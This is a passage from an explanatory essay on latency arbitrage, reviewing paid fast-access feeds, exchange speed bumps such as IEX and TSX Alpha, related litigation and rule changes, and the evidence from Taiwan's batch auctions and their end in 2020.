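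These benefits could be real without justifying the race. It is hard to see which investor gains from a price being correct in six milliseconds instead of seven. Budish and colleagues accept that the firms do useful work, but claim that different rules could get the same work done at lower cost. Answering that claim would take evidence that fast firms would do the work less well without a chance to snipe, not just evidence that they are useful.

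### Buying a head start

Latency arbitrage starts from a public signal, and whoever publishes the signal can sell faster access to it. In 2013, the news company Thomson Reuters was distributing the University of Michigan's survey of consumer confidence, which can move share prices because it hints at how much Americans will spend. The public got the figure at 10:00 in the morning. Thomson Reuters subscribers got it at 9:55, and a smaller group got it at 9:54:58 by paying extra for a feed that programs could read. New York's attorney general investigated, and that July the company suspended the two-second head start but kept the five-minute one.

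Two seconds is barely long enough for a person to read a number and press a button. The settlement that ended the two-second advantage mainly helped other subscribers, especially those with fast machines and cheaper contracts. People who waited for the free figure still got it five minutes late.

*Trump media firm plans to sell high speed access to Truth Social* (Condon, 2026) reports that on 16 July 2026 President Donald Trump's media company announced a paid feed of posts from its social network, where he often reveals decisions about tariffs and war. According to a company statement quoted in Techdirt's *High frequency trading stories*, the feed carries posts from the ten most influential accounts faster than a phone notification, and trading firms had previously relied on watching the site by hand. Novaknown's *Trump's Company Sells Fast Traders a Head Start on His Official Posts* (2026)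 says that the customers are mostly high-frequency firms paying up to $100,000 a month. *Wall Street Is Paying Trump's Company to See His Posts First* (Ehsan, 2026) names Jump Trading and Susquehanna among the reported buyers.

Much of the criticism concerns conflict of interest. Trump is the company's biggest shareholder, so he profits when it sells quick access to his official announcements. Kathleen Clark, a law professor who studies government ethics, called it corruption, and San Francisco has sued the company. Accounts differ on what the customers get. According to a press release Condon cites, traders would see the posts before others. Novaknown reports that each post becomes public for everyone at once, and that the firms are paying for faster delivery and automatic detection.

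That distinction hardly affects the race, though it may matter a great deal in court. In the model, the owner of a stale quote loses even though every firm learns the news at the same time. A market maker without the feed does worse, because it will lose to subscribers nearly every time.

An investor who reads a post on her phone and buys ten seconds later has probably missed the profit, but she hasn't necessarily overpaid, because by then the price reflects the news. The risk falls on investors who already have orders waiting. On 9 April 2025, for example, the S&P 500 rose 9.5 percent when Trump announced a pause on many tariffs. Anyone who had left an order to sell slightly above that morning's price could have sold just before most of the rise.

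The model implies that a high fee for the feed does not by itself widen the spread. The fee leaves fewer firms in the race and gives the president's company some of the money they would have spent on cables and chips. Investors would pay more if the feed set off races that did not happen when firms watched the site by hand. Regulators could check this by applying the London method to the seconds after each post, but they would need the exchanges' records of failed messages, which most regulators do not routinely collect. Making the feed free would let more machines get the posts at the same time, but the race would still end before a person could finish reading the first line.

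## What speed bumps protect

Several exchanges have slowed orders with speed bumps, usually to give market makers time to withdraw or change an outdated quote before a faster firm trades against it. Whether this helps people depends on which orders the exchange delays and who has to update the quote.

### Which orders wait

An order takes liquidity if it trades at once against an offer already in the book, and provides liquidity if it waits there for somebody to accept it. A symmetric speed bump delays both kinds. An asymmetric one delays the orders that take liquidity and lets market makers cancel their quotes without waiting. The delay may be fixed or random. Some exchanges add automatic repricing, in which the exchange's computer moves a waiting order to a new price when the market changes.

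Suppose a share's price jumps on another exchange. A sniper's order to buy at the old price would normally arrive 90 microseconds after the jump, and the market maker's cancellation 100 microseconds after it. The table shows what happens under each design, in microseconds after the jump. In the last row, the exchange's computer updates the quote after 95 microseconds.

| Design | Sniper's order arrives | Old quote disappears | Who wins |
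|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 90 | 100 | Sniper |
| 350 microseconds for every order | 440 | 450 | Sniper |
| 350 microseconds for liquidity-taking orders only | 440 | 100 | Market maker |
| Random 1–3 milliseconds for liquidity-taking orders only | 1,090–3,090 | 100 | Market maker |
| 350 microseconds for every order, with automatic repricing | 440 | 95 | Market maker |

A symmetric delay on its own changes nothing, because it moves the whole race 350 microseconds later and leaves the sniper 10 microseconds ahead.

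A person who placed a sell order from her phone that morning needs at least 200,000 microseconds to react, so if she took the market maker's place, the sniper would beat her in the first four races. Only automatic repricing would protect her, because it doesn't require her to do anything.

### IEX's coil and its signal

The best-known speed bump belongs to IEX, which has run a US stock exchange since 2016. Incoming orders pass through a 38-mile coil of fibre-optic cable, which delays them by 350 microseconds. IEX also uses software to look for signs that a price is about to change. Judge Rosenbaum (2026) explains in *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission* that the coil and the software work together because prices from other exchanges reach the software without the delay.

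Information takes between 185 and 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. If it takes 200 microseconds to reach IEX, the race goes like this:

1. The price starts to rise on another exchange.
2. After 200 microseconds, IEX's software receives the news, predicts the new price and moves the waiting orders whose owners have chosen this protection.
3. A sniper next to IEX gets the same news at the same moment and sends an order to buy at the old price.
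4. The order comes out of the coil 550 microseconds after the price began to move, and the old offer has gone.

A sniper with a private link 50 microseconds faster would still arrive at 500 microseconds, about 300 too late.

IEX first used this method for hidden orders. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let IEX extend it to visible orders. IEX had found that 24 percent of its trading took place during the 0.007 percent of the day when its signal was on, or about 1.6 seconds of a six-and-a-half-hour session. Nobody trading by hand could pick out those moments, so the figure is good evidence that fast firms were targeting them.

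Economists disagree about whether to call the delay symmetric. In *Securing Passive Liquidity*, Le Moign (2024) calls it symmetric because every order a trader sends waits the same 350 microseconds, and so does a market maker's cancellation. In *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?*, Aramian and Comerton-Forde (2023) call it asymmetric in practice because IEX immediately updates pegged orders, which automatically follow the best prices on other exchanges. The difference is whether they count the changes that IEX makes for traders as well as the messages that traders send.

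The choice matters when people cite IEX as evidence. Le Moign reports that a 2019 study by Hu found spreads narrowed by about 3 percent after IEX became an exchange. A purely symmetric delay wouldn't be expected to narrow spreads, because it leaves every race with the same winner, but the repricing could explain the result.

### Too short for a person

IEX's delay is about one six-hundredth of the time a person needs for the simplest reaction. Delaying orders for that long would require roughly 21,700 miles of cable, enough to go most of the way around the Earth. If someone needs three seconds to work out why a price has moved, that is about 8,600 times as long as IEX's delay.

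Other markets have chosen longer delays. Most of the examples below come from a list in Khapko and Zoican (2019), *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*

| Market | Orders delayed | Delay | Percentage of a human reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEX, US shares | All incoming orders | 0.35 milliseconds | 0.2% |
| TSX Alpha, Canadian shares | Mainly liquidity-taking orders | 1–3 milliseconds | 0.5–1.5% |
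| Eurex, German and French share options | Liquidity-taking orders | 1 or 3 milliseconds | 0.5% or 1.5% |
| Thomson Reuters, currencies | Everything except cancellations | 0–3 milliseconds | Up to 1.5% |
| Aequitas NEO, Canadian shares | Liquidity-taking orders | 3–9 milliseconds | 1.5–4.5% |
| ParFX, currencies | All orders | 20–80 milliseconds | 10–40% |
| Interactive Brokers, US shares (proposed) | Liquidity-taking orders | 10–200 milliseconds | 5–100% |

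Only the longest version of the delay that Interactive Brokers proposed would have lasted as long as a simple human reaction. A speed bump doesn't give a person time to change a waiting order herself, but it can still protect the order if the exchange or her broker's software changes it for her.

### Lotteries on currency platforms

The random delays on currency platforms are meant instead to make a tiny lead worthless, whoever has it. ParFX, which opened in 2013, holds every order for a random time between 20 and 80 milliseconds. That same year, EBS, one of the main platforms on which banks trade currencies, began collecting messages that arrived within a few milliseconds of one another and processing them in random order.

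On a platform like ParFX, the delays of two orders can differ by up to 60 milliseconds. If one trader sends an order d milliseconds before another, and each order gets its own random delay, the earlier order wins with probability 1 − (1 − d/60)²/2, as long as d is no more than 60. With a lead of 10 microseconds, it wins 50.02 percent of the time, which gives traders little reason to buy a faster cable. With a lead of one millisecond it wins 51.7 percent of the time, and with a lead of 30 milliseconds, 87.5 percent.

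A program will always beat a person who reacts 200 milliseconds later, because no lottery draw can make up the difference. The lottery helps a bank whose computers are slightly slower than the fastest ones, but not a dealer who watches the screen and clicks.

### Two studies of one exchange in Toronto

The most disputed evidence comes from TSX Alpha, a small Canadian stock exchange that introduced its delay on 21 September 2015. Alpha exempted waiting orders above a minimum size of at least 500 shares, so traders could cancel them instantly. On the same day, it began to pay traders who took liquidity and charge those who provided it, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

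The exemption gave market makers a way to avoid large buyers. Suppose a pension fund wants 3,000 shares, and Alpha and two other exchanges each show 1,000 at the best price. The fund's broker sends orders to all three at once. The other two exchanges fill their orders immediately. Market makers on Alpha see those trades, guess that the price is about to rise, and cancel their offers while the fund's order is still waiting. The fund gets 2,000 shares and pays more for the rest.

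*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that this happened often. Before the change, orders that used up the best price obtained 85 percent of the shares that Alpha displayed, compared with 34 percent afterwards. Market makers elsewhere still had to trade with the large buyers, and they widened their spreads to cover the extra losses. Those on Alpha did not narrow theirs in return. The average quoted spread rose from 3.47 to 3.76 cents a share.

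Chen and colleagues also compared Alpha with CX-2, a rival with nearly the same fees but no delay. Slower traders who posted offers earned 0.65 cents a share less on Alpha than on CX-2. Being fast was worth an extra 0.49 cents a share on CX-2 and 1.61 cents on Alpha. The speed bump made speed more valuable because only firms that could react within about a millisecond could use the exemption, which left everyone else with the trades those firms avoided.

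By contrast, *Speed Segmentation on Exchanges*, a Bank of Canada working paper by Anderson, Andrews and colleagues (2018), found no general increase in trading costs across the market. It compared 240 Canadian stocks with similar American ones that did not trade on Alpha, and even found weak evidence that the spread people actually paid had narrowed by about 0.6 basis points. Le Moign puts the increase that Chen and colleagues found at 0.6 basis points too, so the two studies differ mainly on whether the spread widened or narrowed. A change of that size is about 60 cents for someone who buys C$10,000 of shares and later sells them.

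The studies differ in three respects that could explain the disagreement:

- **Records.** Chen and colleagues used public data from four exchanges, which together handled over 90 percent of trading. Anderson and colleagues had the regulator's records from every Canadian venue.
- **Identifying investors.** The regulator's records show which trading desk sent each order, so Anderson and colleagues could sort small investors from institutions and high-frequency firms. Chen and colleagues had to infer which orders were costly to market makers from the way they spread across exchanges. That method can mislead if brokers change how they send orders, and some did.
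- **Comparison.** Anderson and colleagues built their main estimate on the American stocks and left out a month around the change. Chen and colleagues relied mainly on a comparison of Canadian trading before and after, although they checked it against two American samples.

The Bank of Canada study has fuller records, so it is the better guide to costs across the market. But it doesn't refute the finding that market makers on Alpha were avoiding large orders. Institutions that used Alpha heavily cut back on sending orders to several exchanges at once, which is a sensible response to that behavior. They had more of their orders filled than light users did, but paid spreads about 0.4 basis points wider.

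Small investors largely avoided the problem because a single exchange can usually fill a small order. Anderson and colleagues found that small investors' average trade grew by about 20 shares compared with the American stocks. They attribute this to Alpha's minimum order size, which may therefore have helped small investors more than the delay did.

Neither study can fully separate the effects of the delay from those of the new fees. Chen and colleagues come closer, because they could compare times when Alpha had exempt orders with times when it didn't. Without exempt orders, Alpha performed almost exactly like CX-2.

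### Options in Europe and students in a laboratory

The evidence from Eurex, the German derivatives exchange, is more favourable. In June 2019 the exchange began to delay liquidity-taking orders for French share options by three milliseconds. An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price before a certain date. Options on many of the same companies also traded on Euronext in Paris without a delay, so Le Moign could compare the two exchanges over the year.

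For companies with options on both exchanges, spreads on Eurex narrowed by 8.5 percent and the quantity on offer at the best price rose by 17.3 percent. Euronext improved too, with spreads narrowing by 7.2 percent and the quantity on offer rising by 23.7 percent. Le Moign suggests that fast traders may have moved to Paris and competed harder there. Or something unrelated to the delay may have made trading cheaper on both exchanges. Options that traded only on Eurex showed no significant change in spreads or quantities, which is evidence against the delay having caused the improvement.

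The saving to investors also looks smaller when measured by the prices they paid. In Le Moign's overall estimate for Eurex, the quoted spread fell by 15.9 percent, but the effective spread, which is based on actual trade prices, fell by only 0.6 percent. Eurex had extended the delay to all its share and index options by February 2022. The extension is good evidence that the exchange and its market makers liked the delay, but weaker evidence that anyone else saved much.

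Speed bumps might still be worthwhile if they stopped firms from spending so much on speed. Firms keep that spending secret, so Khapko and Zoican studied it in a laboratory at the University of Toronto. They put 56 management students into groups of three and had them play 32 rounds of a simple race. In each round, the student whose order reached the market first won 100 coins, unless a computer market maker had already cancelled its offer. The students began each round with 10 or 20 coins, which they could keep or spend on a faster connection.

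Without a speed bump, the students spent 75 percent of their coins on speed. A symmetric delay made no difference. An asymmetric delay, which the market maker could avoid, cut spending by 20 percent, to about 60 percent of their coins. The students still had to outrun one another no matter how well the market maker was protected. Lengthening the delay by two seconds reduced spending by a further 8 percent.

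The experiment isolates an incentive that trading firms also face, though students playing for small stakes are a poor guide to how much a firm would cut its spending. The result fits the earlier model, in which snipers race one another as well as the market maker. The students behaved much the same under random and fixed delays, although some theorists had feared that random delays would encourage more spending because a fast trader might draw a shorter delay than a rival.

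### Protecting one fast firm from another

An asymmetric delay shifts an advantage from firms that snipe to firms that post quotes. These are often the same kind of firm, and sometimes the same firm. Critics object that an exchange should not choose between them. US law forbids exchange rules designed to permit unfair discrimination between customers, brokers or dealers.

That objection defeated a plan by Cboe, a large exchange company, to delay liquidity-taking orders on its EDGA stock exchange by four milliseconds. The SEC rejected the plan in February 2020 because Cboe had not shown that the delay was aimed narrowly enough at latency arbitrage or was fair to the traders whose orders would have to wait. Four milliseconds is a fiftieth of human reaction time, so the delay could have helped only traders with programs to cancel their orders for them. Later that year the SEC approved IEX's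 protection for visible orders, which operates only when the signal is on and does not require the order's owner to be fast.

IEX then tried to bring its method to options. A market maker may have to update hundreds or thousands of quotes each time a stock's price changes, because each company has many options with different strike prices and expiration dates. US exchanges list about 11,000 stocks and 1.5 million options. Market makers account for over 99 percent of waiting options orders, since two investors seldom want to trade the same option at the same time.

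IEX says its options software looks for times when the best price on other exchanges no longer fits the price of the underlying share. It then cancels or reprices a market maker's quote, depending on which the market maker chose in advance. The software protects only market makers' quotes, so an investor who leaves her own option order waiting isn't protected. She can benefit only if market makers offer better prices because they feel safer.

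The SEC approved the new exchange, IEX Options, in September 2025. Citadel Securities, a market maker and high-frequency trader that handles about 30 percent of US share-option trading, asked a federal appeals court to overturn the decision. According to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026), Citadel's lawyer Eugene Scalia told the judges that the rule favoured "one sophisticated set of market participants". The SEC had already acknowledged that some market makers would benefit directly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Loses Challenge to SEC Approval of New Options Exchange* (2026).

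On 29 May 2026, the Eleventh Circuit rejected all of Citadel's arguments. Rosenbaum, who wrote the opinion, relied partly on comments from five options market makers. One was spending at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to snipers, and another had left the business because of the cost of keeping up. IEX also collected figures showing that options spreads had almost doubled in ten years while the number of market makers fell. These figures fit the case against latency arbitrage, but they do not show that it caused either change.

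The sharpest dispute was over whether the software would also catch ordinary investors' orders. IEX calculated that the software would affect quotes for less than 0.001 percent of the day on average, or under a quarter of a second. For some options the figure could reach 0.2 percent, or about 47 seconds. Citadel replied that the SEC should have counted orders instead of time, because investors might trade most when prices are moving. Rosenbaum agreed this was possible but noted that Citadel had offered no evidence.

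The ruling shows that the SEC had enough evidence for a reasonable decision, not that IEX Options will save investors money. Notice & Comment's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed*, a legal commentary, stresses how much the judges deferred to the SEC on both the problem and the remedy. Trading records should be a better test of savings. OCC (2026), the clearing house for US options, reports that IEX Options opened on 2 October 2026. IEX planned to add options in stages until the end of that month, so there has been little time to see whether spreads narrow.

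A simpler rule can protect slow people's orders without any signal. In 2016 Aquis, a European stock exchange, banned firms that trade with their own money from taking liquidity. An investor's stale order is safer there, however long she takes to notice it, because the firms most likely to snipe it may not trade against it. Aramian and Comerton-Forde cite a 2023 study in which Qu found that spreads on Aquis narrowed by 11 percent without harm to other exchanges. The ban discriminates more openly than a speed bump does, but its protection does not depend on who has the fastest program.

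### If brokers could ignore a slower exchange

Slower US stock exchanges also depend on Rule 611, the trade-through rule. The SEC's *Regulation NMS Reforms* defines a trade-through as a trade at a worse price than a protected quote on another venue. Suppose IEX has the only offer to sell a share at $10.01, and the lowest offer on every other exchange is $10.02. The rule generally stops another exchange from filling a buyer's order at $10.02 while the IEX offer is available.

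On 11 June 2026, the SEC proposed to abolish the order protection rule. The vote was unanimous, and the SEC said the rule added unnecessary cost and complexity (Gillison, 2026, *Wall Street regulator proposes to scrap ‘order protection rule’*). Public comments were due by 17 August (Sidley, 2026, *SEC Proposes Rescission of the Order Protection Rule*). A senior SEC official expects the repeal in the first quarter of 2027, according to Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026).

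Without the rule, a broker that disliked the delay from IEX's coil could more easily send orders to another exchange. Shares might then trade there at a worse price while an investor's better offer on IEX went unfilled. Brokers would still have a duty to seek the best result for their customers, so they would need a reason to pass over a visibly better price.

TSX Alpha provides the closest evidence. The Canadian regulator required Alpha to give up the protection of a similar rule before introducing its delay. Alpha's market share fell from almost 15 percent to about 4 percent within a week, then recovered to 8 or 9 percent by December. Chen and colleagues found that trades bypassed Alpha's quotes about as often as those of CX-2, which kept its protection. They conclude that the loss of protection had little effect on where brokers sent orders. But protection matters most when only one exchange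 has the best price, and Alpha was almost never that exchange. Alpha also paid traders to trade there.

IEX is in a stronger position than Alpha was. OCC puts IEX's share of US stock trading at over 4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8.5 percent of trading on exchanges. IEX Options would not lose its protection directly, because options exchanges follow a separate plan.

Repeal could also make longer delays easier to try. An exchange with no protected quotes to lose could hold orders for several seconds, long enough for a person to read the news and cancel. But brokers would be free to avoid that exchange, and most customers who want to trade immediately would probably want them to.

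## Batch auctions in theory and in Taiwan

A batch auction removes most of the reason to race to an outdated quote, rather than changing who wins the race, as a speed bump does. The exchange collects orders for a set interval, perhaps a tenth of a second, and executes them together at one price. Budish and colleagues proposed batch auctions as the remedy for latency arbitrage. Taiwan's stock exchange had already used them for decades, and when it stopped using them in 2020, economists could compare trading before and after.

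### One price for everyone

Suppose six orders reach the exchange during one interval:

| Trader | Order | Limit price | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Buy | $10.04 | 100 |
| G | Buy | $10.02 | 150 |
| H | Buy | $10.01 | 200 |
| J | Sell | $10.00 | 150 |
| K | Sell | $10.02 | 150 |
| L | Sell | $10.03 | 200 |

The exchange works out how many shares could change hands at each price and picks the price at which the number is highest:

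| Price | Buyers want | Sellers offer | Shares that can trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 450 | 150 | 150 |
| $10.01 | 450 | 150 | 150 |
| **$10.02** | **250** | **300** | **250** |
| $10.03 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| $10.04 | 100 | 500 | 100 |

Everyone who trades does so at $10.02. F pays two cents less than she was willing to, and J gets two cents more than he asked for. G buys all 150 shares he wanted. K sells only 100, because J asked for a lower price and so sells first. H and L don't trade, but their orders can wait for the next auction.

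The arrival times of the six orders don't affect the result. They could matter only if two sellers had both asked for $10.02, because the exchange would then need a rule for dividing the last 100 shares between them. It could divide them in proportion to the size of each order, but that tempts people to submit larger orders than they want filled. Or it could fill the earlier order first, as Taiwan did, but that brings back a small race.

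### What a head start is worth

Suppose an exchange holds an auction every T seconds, and one trader's orders arrive d seconds sooner than another's. The head start matters only if news breaks so late in the interval that the faster order makes the auction and the slower one misses it. This window lasts d seconds, so the head start matters for a share d/T of all news. If d is longer than T, it always matters.

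| How far behind the slower trader is | 100-millisecond interval | 5-second interval | 1-minute interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 milliseconds (a slower machine) | 0.1% | 0.002% | Under 0.001% |
| 0.2 seconds (a person pressing a button) | 100% | 4% | 0.3% |
| 3 seconds (a person working out what happened) | 100% | 60% | 5% |
| 30 seconds (a person reading a short news story) | 100% | 100% | 50% |

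Holding an auction every 100 milliseconds is enough to end nearly all races between machines, but a person who needs three seconds to respond would still be about 30 auctions late. A five-second interval seems ample if she only has to press a button, but not if she has to think first.

The interval also makes fast traders compete on price instead of speed. In the earlier example, an outdated offer would sell a share now worth $100.10 for $100.01. On a continuous exchange, the first sniper to arrive gains nine cents. In a batch auction, the exchange considers all nine snipers' orders together. With only one share for sale, the snipers outbid one another until the price is close to $100.10, so the seller gets nearly the full value of the share.

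This protects even an investor who can't react because she has gone to lunch after making the offer. She loses much only if one sniper beats the deadline and all the others miss it, so her risk depends on the winner's lead over the next machine rather than on her own reaction time. A typical London winner's lead is at most 0.01 percent of a 100-millisecond interval.

An interval far too short for a person to act in can therefore still protect an order she left waiting, though it gives her no time to change her mind. The protection also depends on competition, because if only one firm is watching a little-traded share, that firm can still buy at the old price.

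Batching also has drawbacks. Anyone in a hurry has to wait, and nobody knows whether an order will be filled until the auction is over. A market maker that has bought more shares than it wants can't sell them before the next auction, and may charge for the risk of holding them.

### Taiwan shortens the interval

Until 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange was the only large one that relied mainly on batch auctions. *Order Choices, Order Execution Quality and Trading Volume* (Tseng, 2024) lists when the exchange made its auctions more frequent. In the early 1990s it held one every two minutes. The last column below gives d/T for a person who reacts three seconds later than a machine.

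| From | Time between auctions | Share of news for which she is too late |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 25 seconds | 12% |
| 2010 | 20 seconds | 15% |
| 1 July 2013 | 15 seconds | 20% |
| 24 February 2014 | 10 seconds | 30% |
| 29 December 2014 | 5 seconds | 60% |
| 23 March 2020 | None (continuous trading) | 100% |

After each auction the exchange published the five best unfilled prices on each side, so traders could see them before the next one. Auctions in small companies' shares never ran as often as the official interval allowed, because the exchange postponed any auction that would have changed nothing. When the official interval was 5 seconds, auctions took place every 5.1 seconds on average for large companies' shares and every 15.4 seconds for small companies' shares.

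### How people changed their orders

Tseng's study is the most direct evidence on how people respond to a faster market, because the exchange's records show whether an order came from an individual or an institution. It covers 120 large and 120 small companies and two of the changes, from 20 seconds to 15 and from 10 to 5.

Institutions hurried even when auctions were 20 seconds apart. Most of their new orders arrived in the first second after an auction, apparently to get a good place in the queue, and about half of the messages they sent in that second were cancellations. Individuals sent orders evenly through the interval, except that they seemed to hold back in the last second or two. Taiwan's auctions made it less useful to be first to a stale quote, but arriving early still helped because the exchange ranked orders at the same price by arrival time.

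The change from 10 seconds to 5 made individuals more cautious about large companies' shares. They sent fewer new orders and offered less attractive prices, while institutions offered better ones. Institutions' share of trading in the 32 busiest stocks, already more than half, rose by about 1.6 percentage points.

Individuals' orders also became less likely to trade in the auction they were sent to, though no less likely to trade by the end of the day. Across the study, about 42 percent of individuals' orders for large companies' shares traded in the first auction, and about 50 percent by the close. Someone saving for retirement can easily wait a few more auctions. Tseng is more worried about people who buy and sell within the day, since they need to trade quickly.

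The earlier change, from 20 seconds to 15, had almost the opposite effect. Individuals offered better prices for large companies' shares and sent more orders for small companies' shares. Tseng suggests that more frequent auctions gave them fresher information about what others were offering. In large companies' shares, individuals pulled back only when the interval fell to about the time it takes to read the last results and decide what to do.

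After the change to 5 seconds, individuals' orders were less exposed to the combined risk of trading at a stale price or missing a trade as the price moved away. Tseng thinks this probably happened because individuals placed fewer and more cautious orders, rather than because they got better at watching the market.

The pace of trading changed for all the shares on the same day, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Tseng used the half-hour opening auction, whose length stayed the same, to filter out each day's market conditions. The main results for large companies held up when Tseng extended the comparison from 15 trading days on each side of the change to 30. The records show that people traded differently, but not that they were harmed. Accounts aren't identified, so it's impossible to tell whether individuals made or lost money. Tseng expects continuous trading to make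 individuals more cautious still, but the data end in early 2015, so this is a forecast.

### The switch to continuous trading

Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, studied how costs changed when the auctions ended. They matched Taiwan's 100 largest companies with Korean ones of similar size, trading volume and volatility, and compared November 2019 through January 2020 with May through July 2020.

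The spread that investors paid has two parts. One is adverse selection, measured by how far the price moved against the market maker in the 15 seconds after a trade. The other, the remainder, covers the market maker's other costs and its profit. Compared with the Korean stocks, adverse selection rose by 36.4 percent and the remainder fell by 10.9 percent. Because the remainder was the larger part to begin with, its fall offset much of the increase in adverse selection, and the spread investors paid rose by 5.1 percent.

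The theory of latency arbitrage predicts the increase in adverse selection, and its size is plausible. The increase implies that about 27 percent of adverse selection after the switch was new, compared with the 33 percent that Aquilina and colleagues had traced to races in London.

The effect on investors was smaller than the 17 percent saving that Aquilina and colleagues calculated for London, but they assumed that a new design would add no costs. Taiwan's auctions may well have added some. Once trading was continuous, market makers could sell unwanted shares at any moment instead of once every five seconds, which may be why the rest of the spread shrank. Indriawan and colleagues could not separate this explanation from others, such as stronger competition between market makers or fixed costs spread over more trades.

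Among the third of companies with the highest trading volume, adverse selection rose by 39 percent and investors paid wider spreads. Among the third with the lowest volume, it rose by 33 percent, but savings elsewhere offset the increase and the cost of trading did not change. Continuous trading did not clearly make prices more accurate, since only one of the four main measures improved.

The amounts are small for an individual. Before the switch, someone who bought NT$100,000 of shares (about US$3,300) and later sold them lost roughly NT$224 to the spread. A 5.1 percent increase adds NT$11 to that loss, while the tax on the sale was NT$300.

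Trading volume rose by 5.8 percent after the switch, but that total doesn't show whether ordinary investors traded more or less. A March 2021 draft of the paper reported less uninformed trading, roughly meaning trading by people with no special knowledge of where the price is going. The November 2021 version puts more emphasis on the rise in total volume and says only that some ordinary investors may have left. *On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (2022), a later seminar abstract from the University of Technology Sydney, says more firmly that some volume unrelated to arbitrage disappeared and that arbitrage added more than was lost. If so, some investors traded less after the switch, but they could have been pension funds as easily as individuals. An undated staff page at the University of Georgia lists the study as a working paper with an invitation to revise and resubmit from the journal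 *Management Science*, so the emphasis may change again.

### A market maker's answer

Citadel Securities' *Why Do Most Markets Trade Continuously Rather Than In Auctions?* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion about the same switch. The firm has a direct interest, because batch auctions would make its speed less valuable. Its analysis is still worth considering because it covers a longer period and includes offers that Indriawan and colleagues left out.

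| | Indriawan and colleagues | Citadel Securities |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Matched Korean stocks | Hong Kong's stock exchange |
| Period | Three months before and after, omitting February to April 2020 | A year before and after |
| Cost of trading | Up 5.1% | Down slightly |
| Shares on offer | 3.4% fewer at the best price | More than twice as many across the five best prices |
| Volatility | Up 5.4% | Down about 18% |
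| Volume | Up 5.8% | Up 15% |

The two studies differ on cost largely because they measured it differently. An auction has no quoted spread, so both needed a substitute. Indriawan and colleagues used the best bid and offer left unfilled after each auction, which let them compare each trade with the midpoint between the two. In the example with six traders, those prices would be H's bid of $10.01 and K's remaining offer at $10.02, a spread of one cent.

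Citadel Securities used volatility over two minutes, reasoning that prices bounce further between buyers and sellers when the spread is wide, but news also moves prices. In *Frequent batch auction versus continuous time auction under order cancellation*, Ge and Yang (2025) built a model in which batch auctions make trading easier and prices more volatile. If the model is right, volatility would be higher where trading is easier, the opposite of what Citadel Securities assumed. Most of the 18 percent fall in volatility also comes from the comparison with Hong Kong, where volatility rose by 12.5 percent while Taiwan's fell by about 5.5 percent.

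The firm estimates that investors saved between NT$550 million and NT$1.36 billion a year. By its own trading volume figures, that is NT$0.80 to NT$2 for every NT$100,000 traded. The extra cost that Indriawan and colleagues found is about NT$6 on the same amount, so a small investor would hardly notice either.

The increase in shares on offer is the stronger part of the firm's case, because nothing similar happened in Hong Kong. A fund that needed more shares than were offered at the best price might have gained even though small buyers paid a little more. But under the old system of batch auctions, buyers could also trade with sellers whose orders arrived between auctions, so the shares on display understate how much could be traded.

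Taiwan's auctions differed slightly from the design in the theory. Citadel Securities quotes Riccò and Wang, two economists who also studied the switch, as calling them "very close" to what Budish and colleagues had proposed. They were similar in length and also used a single price. But theorists usually want arrival time within an interval not to count, and in Taiwan it did. The exchange also introduced new types of order on the day of the switch. Until then, every order had to name a price.

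Timing is the hardest problem for both studies. The auctions ended on 23 March 2020, as the pandemic was pushing down share prices around the world. Indriawan and colleagues left the worst months out of their main comparison, and their results hold when those months are included. They chose South Korea for comparison because it is nearby and handled the early pandemic in a similar way. But South Korea banned short selling (selling borrowed shares) a week before Taiwan's switch, so its market was also disrupted. The study also adjusts for volume and volatility, which the switch may have changed.

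For these reasons, the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages. Indriawan and colleagues have the stronger evidence on costs, because they measured actual trades and matched companies one by one. The rise in adverse selection is large and appears in every group of stocks. The net cost to investors is small, and there may be none in quiet stocks.

### Why most exchanges don't batch

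In Budish, Lee and Shim's model, exchanges avoid auctions to protect the income they earn from selling speed. Taiwan's experience suggests that trading fees are another reason, since continuous trading brought more trades there. If latency arbitrage accounts for the increase, the exchange earns more from the same trades that raise costs for investors.

A regulator could order exchanges to hold auctions, but governments may also want high trading volume. Taiwan's government taxes share sales, so it collects more when people trade more. Tseng adds that officials treat high trading volume as a sign that they are doing their job well.

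Most exchanges that have tried batch auctions have run them alongside continuous trading. In March 2021, the SEC approved Cboe's plan to do this on BYX, one of its smaller US stock exchanges. Cboe and others also run periodic auctions in Europe, which typically last about a tenth of a second and begin only when a buyer and a seller could trade with each other. These auctions became more popular after 2018, when the European Union limited trading in dark pools, which are venues that hide orders. Many customers therefore probably used them to conceal their orders rather than to escape the race for speed. Most trading in European shares is still continuous.

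Auctions held beside a continuous market are a weaker remedy than auctions that replace it, because they cannot protect quotes in the continuous book. They are also a poor test of the theory, since the traders who choose an auction may differ from those who don't. Nearly all of Taiwan's trading was in one place and changed on one day, so its experience is very useful despite the pandemic.

### Auctions slow enough for people

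Most stock exchanges hold one long batch auction every day to set the closing price. On Euronext Amsterdam, trading has been shifting to this auction from the rest of the day. The exchange collects orders for about five minutes after continuous trading stops, so someone who reacts three seconds late is at a disadvantage only on news that arrives in the last three seconds, about 1 percent of the window. Many investors are clearly willing to wait for a single price, but they may do so less to avoid fast traders than to get the closing price, which index funds use to value their holdings. The shift also leaves fewer buyers and sellers for anyone who wants to trade in the morning.

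Cryptocurrency markets show why collecting orders is not enough without a single price. Ethereum, a widely used blockchain, adds a block of transactions every 12 seconds, but it processes the transactions in each block one after another, in an order chosen by whoever assembles the block. A trading program can therefore pay to buy just before a customer does and sell just after, profiting from the price rise that her purchase causes. CoW Swap, a trading service that uses batch auctions, gives everyone who trades the same two currencies in a batch the same price, which makes a place in the order worth much less. But it relies on competing programs to work out how to fill each batch, and few customers could check whether those programs found the best result.

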